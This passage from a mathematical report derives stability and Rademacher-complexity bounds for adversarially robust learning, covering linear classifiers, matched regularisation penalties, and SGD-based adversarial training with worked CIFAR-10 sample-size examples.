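$$F_S(w_{S^i}) - F_S(w_S) = F_{S^i}(w_{S^i}) - F_{S^i}(w_S) + \tfrac1n[\ell(w_{S^i}; z_i) - \ell(w_S; z_i)] + \tfrac1n[\ell(w_S; z_i') - \ell(w_{S^i}; z_i')].$$

3. The first difference on the right is at most zero, because $w_{S^i}$ minimises $F_{S^i}$. Each bracket is at most $L\Delta$. Together with step 1 this gives $\lambda\Delta^2 \le 2L\Delta/n$, and so $\Delta \le 2L/(\lambda n)$.
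4. The loss at any test point changes by at most $L\Delta$, which proves

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, treat a wider family of penalties. Their bound depends on a constant $C$, which measures how much lower the penalty is at the midpoint of two solutions than at the solutions themselves. For the squared norm, the parallelogram law gives $C = \frac12$ and hence the same bound. (The paper prints an extra factor of $\sqrt{M/\lambda}$ in $C$ for this penalty, which the parallelogram law does not support.)

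Step 3 discards a difference that is at most $-\lambda\Delta^2$, by step 1 applied to the other sample. Keeping it halves both bounds, to $\Delta \le L/(\lambda n)$ and $\beta \le L^2/(\lambda n)$. The halved bound on $\Delta$ is exact in at least one case. The averaging rule $\hat w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ minimises the linear loss $-y\langle w, x\rangle$ with $\lambda = \frac12$. If inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$, then $L = B$ and the bound is $2B/n$. Replacing an input $x$ of length $B$ with $-x$ moves $\hat w$ by exactly this amount.

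### The sample size after tuning the penalty

For fixed $\lambda$ the constant $\beta$ falls as $1/n$, but a fixed penalty also holds the weights back from fitting the data. Let $w^*$ be the best vector of length at most $W$. Since $w_S$ minimises the penalised objective, its empirical risk exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most $\lambda W^2$. Adding this to the stability term bounds the expected excess risk:

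$$\mathbb E\,R(w_S) - R(w^*) \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} + \lambda W^2.$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = (L/W)\sqrt{2/n}$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $2\sqrt2\,LW/\sqrt n$. An expected excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs no more than

$$n = \frac{8L^2W^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. With $L = 2$, $W = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 3,200. Tuning changes the rate, because the penalty now weakens as the sample grows and $\beta$ falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Regularization and Stability*, show that every problem with a convex, Lipschitz loss and bounded parameters is learnable, and the formula gives a sufficient sample size for such problems.

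### Taking the worst perturbation

The proof used only convexity and the Lipschitz constant, and the adversarial loss inherits both. For each fixed perturbation $\delta$, the function $\ell(w; x+\delta, y)$ is convex in $w$. Between two weight vectors, each of these functions lies below the chord joining its own end values, and therefore below the chord joining the two maxima. So the maximum over $\delta$ is convex too. By the earlier inequality for the difference between two maxima, its Lipschitz constant $L_r$ is no larger than that of the ordinary loss over all the inputs the adversary can reach. Penalised minimisation of the adversarial loss is therefore uniformly stable with

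$$\beta_r \le \frac{2L_r^2}{\lambda n}.$$

For fixed $\lambda$, the $1/n$ rate holds at every radius where $L_r$ is finite. The argument does not require a smooth loss, so it still applies when an $\ell_\infty$ adversary introduces kinks. It also applies when the maximum over $\delta$ is hard to compute, but the learner must minimise the true adversarial loss. If the learner trains against an approximate attack such as PGD, the perturbation changes with $w$, and the loss at the perturbed input need not be convex in $w$.

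The radius affects the bound only through $L_r$, and for some models $L_r$ does not depend on the radius. A support vector machine can classify by a linear function of features computed from $x$, and the length of the feature vector then replaces the length of $x$. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, every feature vector has length 1, so $L_r = 1$ for the hinge loss at every radius and the bound is the same with and without an adversary. The adversary can still do harm, because the lowest robust risk among functions of a given norm can still rise with $r$.

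### The adversarial loss of a linear predictor

For linear predictors on the raw input, the maximum has the closed form that the Background used without proof. Suppose the loss is $\phi(m)$, where $m = y\langle w, x\rangle$ is the margin and $\phi$ never increases. The adversary raises the loss most by lowering the margin most. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\langle w, \delta\rangle$, and Hölder's inequality limits this change to $\|\delta\|\,\|w\|_* \le r\|w\|_*$ in absolute value. The limit is attainable. Against an $\ell_2$ ball the adversary takes $\delta = -y\,r\,w/\|w\|_2$, and against an $\ell_\infty$ ball it shifts every coordinate by $r$ in the direction opposite to $y$ times the sign of its weight. Hence

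$$\ell_r(w; x, y) = \phi\big(y\langle w, x\rangle - r\|w\|_*\big).$$

The perturbation term $r\|w\|_*$ is inside the loss, so whether it penalises the norm depends on the data, unlike the regulariser $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, which always does. With the hinge loss, an example whose margin exceeds $1 + r\|w\|_*$ adds nothing to the loss and so does not penalise the norm.

The closed form also gives the Lipschitz constant. Let $\phi$ have slope between $-1$ and 0, as the hinge and logistic losses do, and let inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$. When $w$ changes to $w'$, the inner product changes by at most $B\|w - w'\|_2$ and the norm term by at most $r\|w - w'\|_*$. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times as large as the Euclidean norm. So

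$$L_r = B + r \quad (\ell_2), \qquad L_r = B + r\sqrt d \quad (\ell_\infty).$$

For the hinge loss, neither constant can be smaller without further assumptions on the data, because an input of length $B$ that points directly away from its correct side attains each one. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, this input lies along a corner of the cube.

### The ratio and a worked example

The sufficient sample size is proportional to $L_r^2$. Keeping $W$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, an adversary therefore multiplies it by

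$$\left(1 + \frac rB\right)^2 \quad (\ell_2), \qquad \left(1 + \frac{r\sqrt d}{B}\right)^2 \quad (\ell_\infty).$$

These factors are this report's own calculation from the stability bound, and each is a ratio of two upper bounds. Fixing $\lambda$ and requiring a given generalisation gap gives the same factors, because $\beta_r$ is also proportional to $L_r^2$.

For CIFAR-10, $d = 3{,}072$, and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$ gives $r\sqrt d \approx 1.74$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-white image has length $\sqrt d \approx 55.4$, and setting $B = \sqrt d$ gives a factor of 1.06. With $B = 2$, the factor is 3.5. That value of $B$ requires every image to lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 from some reference picture, a root-mean-square difference of at most about 9 grey levels out of 255 per coordinate. Ordinary photographs differ far more than that, but $B = 2$ illustrates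 what happens when the perturbation is nearly as large as the variation between inputs.

An image's Euclidean norm also depends on the choice of origin. If the origin is mid-grey, every coordinate lies between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, and the norm is at most $\sqrt d/2$. The table gives sample sizes that suffice for $W = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Bound $B$ on input length | Sufficient $n$ at $r = 0$ | Sufficient $n$ at $r = 8/255$ | Ratio | Difference |
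|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.4 (measured from black) | 2,458,000 | 2,614,000 | 1.06 | 157,000 |
| 27.7 (measured from mid-grey) | 614,000 | 694,000 | 1.13 | 79,500 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 11,200 | 3.5 | 8,000 |

The ratio and the difference move in opposite directions. Subtracting mid-grey from every image roughly doubles the percentage increase, from 6% to 13%, but cuts the sufficient sample to about a quarter at either radius. A small ratio can mean that the bound without an adversary was already very loose. Subtracting mid-grey also changes the comparison class, because the decision boundaries then pass through grey instead of black.

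The 6% disappears if the adversary has to return a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. No perturbed input is then longer than $\sqrt d$, so the Lipschitz constant stays at $\sqrt d$ and the ratio in the first row is exactly 1. For an $\ell_2$ adversary with radius $128/255$ and no such restriction, the factor is 1.02 at $B = \sqrt d$ and 1.56 at $B = 2$.

### A closer look at the proof lowers the factor

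The factor of 3.5 is partly an artefact of treating the adversarial loss as an arbitrary Lipschitz function. In the closed form, the term $r\|w\|_*$ is the same for every example. The losses of the old and new examples enter step 2 of the proof with opposite signs, so the two norm terms cancel if both losses are on their sloping part.

Let $s$ and $s'$, both between 0 and 1, be the rates at which the two losses fall as their margins grow. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the two brackets in step 2 then add up to at most

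$$\big[(s + s')B + |s - s'|\,r\sqrt d\,\big]\Delta.$$

This expression is largest when both rates are 1 or when one is 1 and the other 0, so it never exceeds the greater of $2B\Delta$ and $(B + r\sqrt d)\Delta$. Using step 1 for both samples gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\max(2B,\; B + r\sqrt d)}{2\lambda n}.$$

If $r\sqrt d \le B$, this is $B/(\lambda n)$, the same bound as without an adversary. The perturbation then affects $\beta_r$ only once, when the small change in the weights changes the adversarial loss at the test point. This gives $\beta_r \le B(B + r\sqrt d)/(\lambda n)$, and after tuning $\lambda$ the factor is $1 + r\sqrt d/B$ without the square. At $B = 2$, changing only the proof, and not the learning problem or the algorithm, lowers the factor from 3.5 to 1.87.

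### The same class through Rademacher complexity

Stability analyses one algorithm. The more common approach in the literature on adversarial perturbations bounds the gap of every classifier in the class at once, using the Rademacher complexity of the class. To define it, attach a random sign $\sigma_i$ to each training example, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $f$ range over the class $\mathcal F$:

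$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(z_i)\right].$$

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a function class measures how well its best function can match random noise on a sample of $n$ points. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - q$, the risk of every classifier in the class exceeds its empirical risk by at most $2\mathfrak R_S + 3\sqrt{\ln(2/q)/(2n)}$, where $\mathfrak R_S$ is the complexity of the losses. Applying a loss with slope between $-1$ and 0 to the margins does not increase their complexity, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the margins. For linear classifiers with $\|w\|_2 \le W$ and inputs with $\|x\|_2 \le B$, this is at most $WB/\sqrt n$.

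An adversary subtracts $r\|w\|_*$ from every margin. Because this term is the same for all examples, it enters the complexity multiplied by the average of the $n$ random signs. That average is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size and is as often positive as negative. A large norm improves the match with the signs only when the average is negative, so the complexity grows by at most $r/(2\sqrt n)$ times the largest dual norm in the class.

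Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved upper and lower bounds of this kind for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended them to attacks in any $\ell_p$ norm, with explicit constants. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\|w\|_2 \le W$, their result is

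$$\max\left(\mathfrak R_S,\; \frac{rW\sqrt d}{2\sqrt{2n}}\right) \;\le\; \mathfrak R_{S,r} \;\le\; \mathfrak R_S + \frac{rW\sqrt d}{2\sqrt n},$$

where $\mathfrak R_S$ and $\mathfrak R_{S,r}$ are the complexities of the ordinary and the worst-case margins. The two sides are never more than a factor of $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.4$ apart.

The expected excess risk of a robust empirical risk minimiser over this class is at most twice the complexity, so $4W^2(B + r\sqrt d/2)^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice. At $r = 0$ this bound equals the sample size from the halved stability bound. An adversary raises it by a factor of $(1 + r\sqrt d/(2B))^2$, which is 1.03 for $B = \sqrt d$ and 2.06 for $B = 2$. Three valid proofs therefore give factors of 3.5, 2.06 and 1.87 at $B = 2$. The sharper stability bound gives the lowest factor when $r\sqrt d$ is below about $1.4B$, and the Rademacher bound does above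 that.

The lower bound does not by itself show that some of this increase is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns complexity and not generalisation, but argue that complexity usually tracks the largest gap in the class closely. The linear loss $-m$ is an exception. Its adversarial version is $-y\langle w, x\rangle + r\|w\|_*$, and the norm term adds the same amount to the robust risk and the empirical robust risk, so it cancels in the gap and each classifier's robust gap is the same at every radius. The complexity still grows with $r$, because the lower bound comes entirely from the norm term. For other losses, the radius affects the gap through the bend in the loss, where the adversary changes the loss on some examples but not on others. Lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm have to come from particular distributions, such as the Gaussian clouds of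 Schmidt and colleagues.

### Bounds in which the radius moves elsewhere

Some published bounds seem to show that adversarial robustness requires almost no extra samples. In *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) train on the surrogate loss $\max(0, 2 - m/\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the perturbation radius times the classifier's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. They prove that the robust error is at most the sum of the average surrogate loss on the training data, $2/\zeta$ times the ordinary Rademacher complexity, and a confidence term. They conclude that the sample complexity differs from the non-adversarial case only by constants.

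The complexity term in this bound shrinks as the adversary gets stronger, but Bertolace and colleagues explain that a larger $\zeta$ also makes the surrogate a looser approximation of the robust error. An example with margin $m$ has zero surrogate loss only if $m \ge 2\zeta$. Doubling the radius $\zeta$ therefore halves the complexity term but also doubles the margin that every training example must reach. The adversary's effect appears in the training loss instead of the gap. As in the stability bound, the order in $n$ is the same with and without an adversary, but this is not evidence that reaching a given robust error takes equally many examples in both cases.

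*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) moves each example to its worst permitted position, which turns the robust risk into an ordinary risk under a shifted distribution. This distribution depends on the classifier but always stays within a transport distance of $r$ from the original, so a bound on the worst risk within that distance covers every classifier. The paper's bound reduces to an ordinary one at $r = 0$ and applies to multi-class problems. The paper also cites a result by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of half-space classifiers does not increase under attack, so by that measure linear classification needs no extra samples.

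### Matching the penalty to the attack

The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because the penalty controls the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, while an $\ell_\infty$ adversary exploits their $\ell_1$ norm. More generally, Awasthi and colleagues show that if $\|w\|_p \le W$ and the attack uses the $\ell_s$ norm, the largest dual norm in the class is $W$ times the greater of 1 and $d^{\,1 - 1/s - 1/p}$. The table gives this multiplier for $d = 3{,}072$.

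| Attack norm | Weights bounded in $\ell_1$ | Weights bounded in $\ell_2$ | Weights bounded in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The radius term does not depend on the dimension whenever $1/s + 1/p \ge 1$. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty whose order $p$ lies between 1 and the order of the dual norm. In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that an $\ell_1$ penalty could reduce the robust generalisation gap, and that the gap widened as the input dimension grew.

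The table overstates the advantage of the $\ell_1$ norm, because bounding the $\ell_1$ norm by $W$ allows fewer classifiers than bounding the $\ell_2$ norm by the same $W$. A vector with $k$ equal nonzero weights has an $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt k$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. If the best classifier uses all 3,072 coordinates equally, the $\ell_1$ bound has to be 55.4 times as large as the $\ell_2$ bound, which removes the advantage.

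Suppose that $B = 2$ and that no single coordinate exceeds $2/\sqrt d \approx 0.036$. The ordinary complexity for $\ell_1$-bounded weights is at most $W\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ times the largest coordinate, a standard bound that Awasthi and colleagues also state. Without an adversary, the $\ell_1$ bound is the smaller of the two if the classifier spreads its weight evenly over at most 176 coordinates. At $r = 8/255$, this limit rises to 297. With a larger radius, the $\ell_1$ penalty therefore gives the smaller bound for a wider range of classifiers, though still only for sparse ones.

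*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) replaces such comparisons of upper bounds with an exact calculation in a simple model. Inputs are Gaussian, a hidden linear rule generates the labels, possibly with noise, and $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. In this limit, the robust error of the penalised minimiser converges to a value that depends on the learned weights' overlap with the hidden rule, their $\ell_2$ norm and their dual norm. A system of equations determines these three numbers, and the paper shows the predicted curves alongside simulations with $d = 1{,}000$. An earlier analysis by Tanner and colleagues covered only $\ell_2$ penalties.

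The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but the adversary can flip the prediction. For a linear classifier and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the adversary can flip predictions for inputs within a Euclidean distance of $r\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 inputs with $r = 8/255$, this distance would be 0.03 for a classifier that uses one coordinate and 1.74 for one that weights all coordinates equally. A penalty that favours sparse weights reduces this distance.

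Vilucchio and colleagues compared $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ penalties against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each with its best $\lambda$, and found that the $\ell_1$ penalty gave the lowest robust error when data were scarce. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which went to zero as the number of examples per dimension went to zero only for that penalty. The $\ell_1$ penalty did not beat the $\ell_2$ penalty everywhere, but it did when the radius was large and data were scarce. With as many examples as dimensions, the best order of the penalty moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the radius grew, with intermediate orders best at intermediate radii. The Rademacher bounds are consistent with the direction of this change but do not predict that it is gradual. The exact results hold for Gaussian inputs and linear classifiers, and the transition may occur elsewhere for real images.

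### From excess risk to robust error

All the factors above apply to excess risk at fixed $W$, measured against the best classifier of that norm at the same radius. That classifier's robust risk rises with $r$. When the classes are well separated, one can instead fix the robust error and see how much the sufficient sample size grows with $r$.

Suppose some unit vector $u$ classifies every input with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and the adversary has an $\ell_2$ radius $r < \gamma$. The vector $u/(\gamma - r)$ has a worst-case margin of at least 1 everywhere, so its robust hinge loss is zero. Its length is $W = 1/(\gamma - r)$. The hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the tuned bound guarantees an expected robust error of at most $\varepsilon$ once

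$$n \ge \frac{8(B + r)^2}{(\gamma - r)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $B = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 3,200 examples at $r = 0$, 20,000 at $r = 0.5$ and about 673,000 at $r = 0.9$. The increase at $r = 0.5$ is a factor of 6.25, of which the Lipschitz constant contributes a factor of 1.56 and the longer comparison vector a factor of 4. With $W = 1$, the bound at $r = 0.5$ would be only 5,000 examples, but the benchmark could then have a robust hinge loss of 0.5. These figures are also upper bounds, but they show that as $r$ approaches the margin $\gamma$, the radius raises the bound far more through its effect on the benchmark than through its effect on stability.

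### Where convexity ends

The stability proof does not extend to neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its parameters and Step 1 therefore fails. The objective can have several minima of nearly equal depth, and replacing one example can change which is lowest, so the learned parameters may move far even when the sample is large.

Complexity bounds do not need convexity, but those for networks are weaker. Yin and colleagues prove that if the only limit on the weight matrices is the product of their spectral norms, the complexity of the worst-case margins under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is at least proportional to $r\sqrt{d/n}$. They contrast this with an upper bound for a more restricted class of networks on unperturbed inputs, which grows only logarithmically with dimension. For networks with one hidden layer, they also bound a computable surrogate that is never below the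 adversarial zero-one loss. This bound has no polynomial dependence on dimension if the sum of the absolute values of the first weight matrix's entries is bounded.

Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial loss of one-hidden-layer networks directly. Their general bound contains the factor $1 + \sqrt{d(k+1)\ln 36}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden units. For CIFAR-10 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is about 1,055. The sufficient sample size grows with the square of the factor, so the factor alone multiplies that size by more than a million. They call the dependence on the number of hidden units problematic, and their second bound replaces the factor with quantities computed from the data.

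## Stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial loss

The stability bounds for regularised learning apply to an exact minimiser. In practice, people run a gradient method for a limited time and keep the parameters it has reached. The usual choice is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks one training example at random at each step and moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of the loss at that example:

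$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \tau\,\nabla\ell(w_t; z_{i_t}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size and $i_t$ is the index of the chosen example. Adversarial training is essentially SGD on $\ell_r$, with small batches instead of single examples and an approximate attack instead of the exact maximum. In a short run, SGD is stable without a penalty because no single example can move the parameters far.

### Smooth convex losses

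Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, turned this observation into a bound. Suppose the loss is convex in $w$, has Lipschitz constant $L$, and is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $H\|w - w'\|_2$ between any two parameter settings $w$ and $w'$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the parameters that SGD reaches after $t$ steps on $S$ and on $S^i$, with the same starting point and the same random choices.

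1. With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs use the same example. Let $g$ and $g'$ be its gradients at the two current settings $w$ and $w'$. The step changes the squared distance to
$$\Delta_t^2 - 2\tau\langle g - g', w - w'\rangle + \tau^2\|g - g'\|_2^2.$$
For a smooth convex function, the inner product is at least $\|g - g'\|_2^2/H$. If $\tau \le 2/H$, the step therefore cannot push the two runs apart.
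2. With probability $1/n$, SGD picks the replaced example, and the runs follow different gradients. Each gradient has length at most $L$, so the distance grows by at most $2L\tau$.
3. The expected distance starts at zero and grows by at most $2L\tau/n$ per step. After $T$ steps it is at most $2LT\tau/n$, and multiplying by $L$ gives
$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2T\tau}{n}.$$

The product $T\tau$ has the same role as $1/\lambda$ had for a penalty, since a longer run fits the data better but is less stable. Averaging the parameters over the run halves the stability bound. Hardt and colleagues add SGD's remaining training error to this bound and tune the step size. If $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, the expected excess risk is at most $\sqrt3\,DL/\sqrt n$ after $n$ steps, and the constant falls towards $\sqrt2$ as the run gets longer. Repeated passes over the data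 therefore do not weaken the guarantee for smooth convex losses.

### The worst perturbation creates a kink

The adversarial loss is convex and Lipschitz whenever the ordinary loss is, but it need not be smooth. Take a single weight $w$ and the linear loss $-ywx$. Its gradient, $-yx$, does not depend on $w$, so the loss is as smooth as possible, with $H = 0$. An adversary of radius $r$ turns it into

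$$\ell_r(w; x, y) = -ywx + r|w|,$$

whose slope jumps from $-yx - r$ to $-yx + r$ as $w$ passes zero. The jump occurs because the worst perturbation switches direction when the weight changes sign.

A gradient step can now push two runs apart even when both use the same example. Suppose $x = 0$, $r = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and the two runs are at $0.001$ and $-0.001$. The step moves them to $-0.009$ and $0.009$, so the distance between them grows ninefold.

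The kink disappears if the loss is strongly concave in the input, because the worst perturbation then changes gradually with $w$. For example, adding $-\mu x^2/2$ to the linear loss makes the adversarial loss at $x = 0$ equal to $w^2/(2\mu)$ near $w = 0$, and its slope changes at a rate of at most $1/\mu$. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) analysed the strongly concave case, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues recount in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022). The bound of Hardt and colleagues then holds and does not depend on the perturbation radius, although the largest permitted step shrinks with $\mu$. But strong concavity fails even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in the input.

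### Bounds that do without smoothness

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, dropped the smoothness assumption. Convexity alone still guarantees that the inner product in step 1 is not negative, and two gradients differ by at most $2L$. The squared distance therefore grows by at most $4L^2\tau^2$ per step. Because the squares add up and not the distances, the kinks contribute at most $2L\tau\sqrt T$ to the distance after $T$ steps. The full bound is

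$$\beta \le 4L^2\left(\tau\sqrt T + \frac{T\tau}{n}\right).$$

The first term does not fall with $n$ unless the step size does. For parameters confined to a ball of radius $R$, a common choice for one pass over the data is $T = n$ and $\tau = R/(L\sqrt n)$. The first term is then $4LR$, twice the width of the range the losses can take. Taking more, smaller steps fixes this. Bassily and colleagues prove that about $n^2$ steps of suitably small size give an expected excess risk of order $LR/\sqrt n$, the best possible order. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also obtains optimal bounds for losses such as the hinge loss, using a version of on-average stability and balancing stability against computation.

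Bassily and colleagues also show that any general bound on the distance between parameters must include the $\sqrt T$ term. In their construction, the loss on ordinary examples is the largest of many coordinates minus a tiny offset, or zero if that is larger. SGD starts at the origin, where this loss is flat, and stays there if it draws only ordinary examples. One of the two samples also contains a single example whose loss has a slight slope. Once SGD draws that example, the parameters leave the flat region and every later step moves along a new coordinate, so after $T$ such steps the distance is about $\tau\sqrt T$. The construction needs at least $\min(T, 1/\tau^2)$ dimensions, and they note that it would fail if SGD started from a random point.

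Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) applied this non-smooth bound to adversarial training. As Xiao and colleagues object, the bound does not depend on the perturbation radius $r$, so it does not approach the smooth bound as $r$ goes to zero.

### Approximate smoothness

Xiao and colleagues closed this gap by measuring how far from smooth the adversarial loss is. Let $M$ bound how fast the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the input (in this section $M$ no longer denotes the upper limit of the loss). For two settings $w$ and $w'$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the worst perturbed versions of the same input. Both lie within $r$ of $x$, so they lie within $2r$ of each other. Moving from $w$ to $w'$ at a fixed input changes the gradient by at most $H\|w - w'\|_2$, and moving from $x_1$ to $x_2$ changes it by at most $2Mr$. Hence

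$$\|\nabla\ell_r(w) - \nabla\ell_r(w')\|_2 \le H\|w - w'\|_2 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = 2Mr.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is called the slack. In the one-weight example, $M = 1$ and the slope jumps by exactly $2r$, so the slack cannot be smaller in general. For logistic regression with weights of length at most $W$ and inputs of length at most $B$, $M \le 1 + WB/4$. For a network, $M$ can be large because it must hold for every parameter setting.

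When both runs use the same example, a step of size at most $1/H$ can now push them apart by at most $\tau\kappa$. The expected distance therefore grows by at most $(\kappa + 2L/n)\tau$ per step, and the expected robust generalisation gap is at most

$$L\left(\kappa + \frac{2L}{n}\right)T\tau.$$

At $r = 0$ this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues. If the training attack misses the worst perturbation by up to $a$, each run's gradient is off by up to $Ma$, and the slack rises to $2M(r + a)$. Since $a$ cannot exceed $2r$, a poor attack can at most triple the radius term. Xiao and colleagues connect this to the observation that training against weak attacks generalises worse.

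To bring the gap below a target $s$, the bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{2L^2T\tau}{s - L\kappa T\tau}.$$

With $L = M = 1$, $T\tau = 10$ and $s = 0.1$, the formula gives 200 examples at $r = 0$, 400 at $r = 0.0025$ and 1,000 at $r = 0.004$. At $r = 0.005$ the denominator is zero, and no finite sample is enough. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 350 times the radius of 0.005.

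### The best time to stop

The same bound gives a possible explanation for robust overfitting. Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the training error of SGD, $D^2/(T\tau) + L^2\tau$, and obtain a bound on the excess robust risk:

$$L\kappa T\tau + \frac{2L^2T\tau}{n} + \frac{D^2}{T\tau} + L^2\tau.$$

Training longer reduces only the third term. For a fixed step size, the sum is smallest when

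$$T\tau = \frac{D}{\sqrt{L\kappa + 2L^2/n}},$$

where it equals $2D\sqrt{L\kappa + 2L^2/n} + L^2\tau$. After this point the bound rises, and the slack makes it rise sooner and faster. With $L = M = D = 1$ and 200 examples, the best value of $T\tau$ is 10 without an adversary and 7.1 at $r = 0.005$. With unlimited data it is 10 at $r = 0.005$, and the bound cannot fall below 0.2. Without an adversary, unlimited data would allow training to go on indefinitely, and only the term $L^2\tau$ would remain.

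The best stopping time depends on constants that are unknown in practice, so Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing it with a validation set. They also prove that averaging the parameters over the run halves the bound on the gap without changing the bound on the training error. A cyclic schedule, in which the step size rises from zero to $2\tau$ and falls back to zero, has the same total step length as a constant step size of $\tau$. It therefore has the same bound, and helps only because it usually needs fewer steps.

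### Two refinements that keep the radius term

The constant $L$ covers the worst data set and the worst parameters, so the bound is the same for easy and difficult distributions. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use on-average stability to bring in the distribution. Let $\nu$ be the typical distance between the gradient at one example and the gradient of the robust risk, and let $\rho$ be the excess robust risk at the starting point. For a single pass with a constant step size, their bound on the gap is

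$$L\kappa T\tau + \frac{2LT\tau}{n}\left[(1 + \sqrt2)\,\nu + 2\sqrt{\kappa L}\right] + \frac{4L\sqrt{\rho T\tau}}{n}.$$

When the gradients vary little between examples and the starting point is already good, the terms that fall with $n$ become much smaller. In the running example at $r = 0.0025$, setting $\nu = \rho = 0.1$ lowers the sufficient sample size from 400 to 234. With $\nu = 1$ the constants are worse than those of the uniform bound, so the advantage depends on the data. The first term does not change, and the sample size still diverges at $r = 0.005$. Wang and colleagues also use the bound's dependence on the distribution to explain why the gap shrinks when poisoning the training data makes the robust risk on the poisoned distribution low.

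The other refinement spreads the data over $K$ learners with $N$ examples each. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, each learner takes an adversarial gradient step on one of its own examples and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a network. The bound for every learner is

$$2L\left(Mr + \frac{L}{KN}\right)T\tau,$$

which is the bound of Xiao and colleagues with $n = KN$. Ten learners would need 20, 40 and 100 examples each at the three radii with finite sample sizes. Adding learners has no effect on the radius term.

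The bound does not depend on how the learners are connected, and it holds even if they never communicate. This is possible because the gap compares a learner's risk with its average loss on all the learners' data. An isolated learner is not trained on most of those examples, so its loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk.

The paper tests the bound on logistic regression with 10 learners, 10 examples each and 200 input dimensions. The classes are Gaussian, with 10% of labels flipped. Over 15 trials, the robust gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps, and fully connected learners had smaller gaps than isolated ones. The results support the predicted direction of these effects, but because the sample size was fixed, they cannot show whether the gap would persist with more data.

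### Whether the sample size really diverges

A diverging upper bound means only that the proof gives no guarantee. Xiao and colleagues do supply a lower bound. They prove that for some convex, approximately smooth losses, the expected distance between the two runs is at least of order

$$\kappa\tau\sqrt T + \frac{LT\tau}{n}.$$

Its first term does not fall with $n$ either, but it does not establish a lower bound on the sample size, for three reasons. First, it concerns the distance between parameters, and parameters can be far apart while their losses are nearly equal. Second, the losses are a rescaled version of the construction by Bassily and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues do not show that they arise from maximising a smooth loss over perturbations. Third, the proof follows gradient descent on the whole sample. For SGD, Bassily and colleagues have an extra factor of $T/n$ when $T$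 is below $n$, because the runs are identical until SGD draws the replaced example.

Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks, without an adversary, on data sets that differed in one example. They found that the distance between the networks' parameters and the generalisation gap often moved together in practice. But this correlation doesn't turn a lower bound on one into a lower bound on the other.

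The linear loss is a counterexample to the divergence. Its norm term, which is $r\|w\|_2$ against an $\ell_2$ adversary, cancels in the robust gap, leaving the inner product of $w$ with the difference between the sample average of $yx$ and its expectation. The expected length of this difference is at most $B/\sqrt n$. If $B + r \le 1$, we can take $L = M = 1$, and a run that starts at zero with $T\tau = 10$ ends at a vector of length at most 10. The expected gap is therefore at most $10/\sqrt n$, so at $r = 0.005$, 10,000 examples bring it below 0.1, while the formula gives an infinite sample size.

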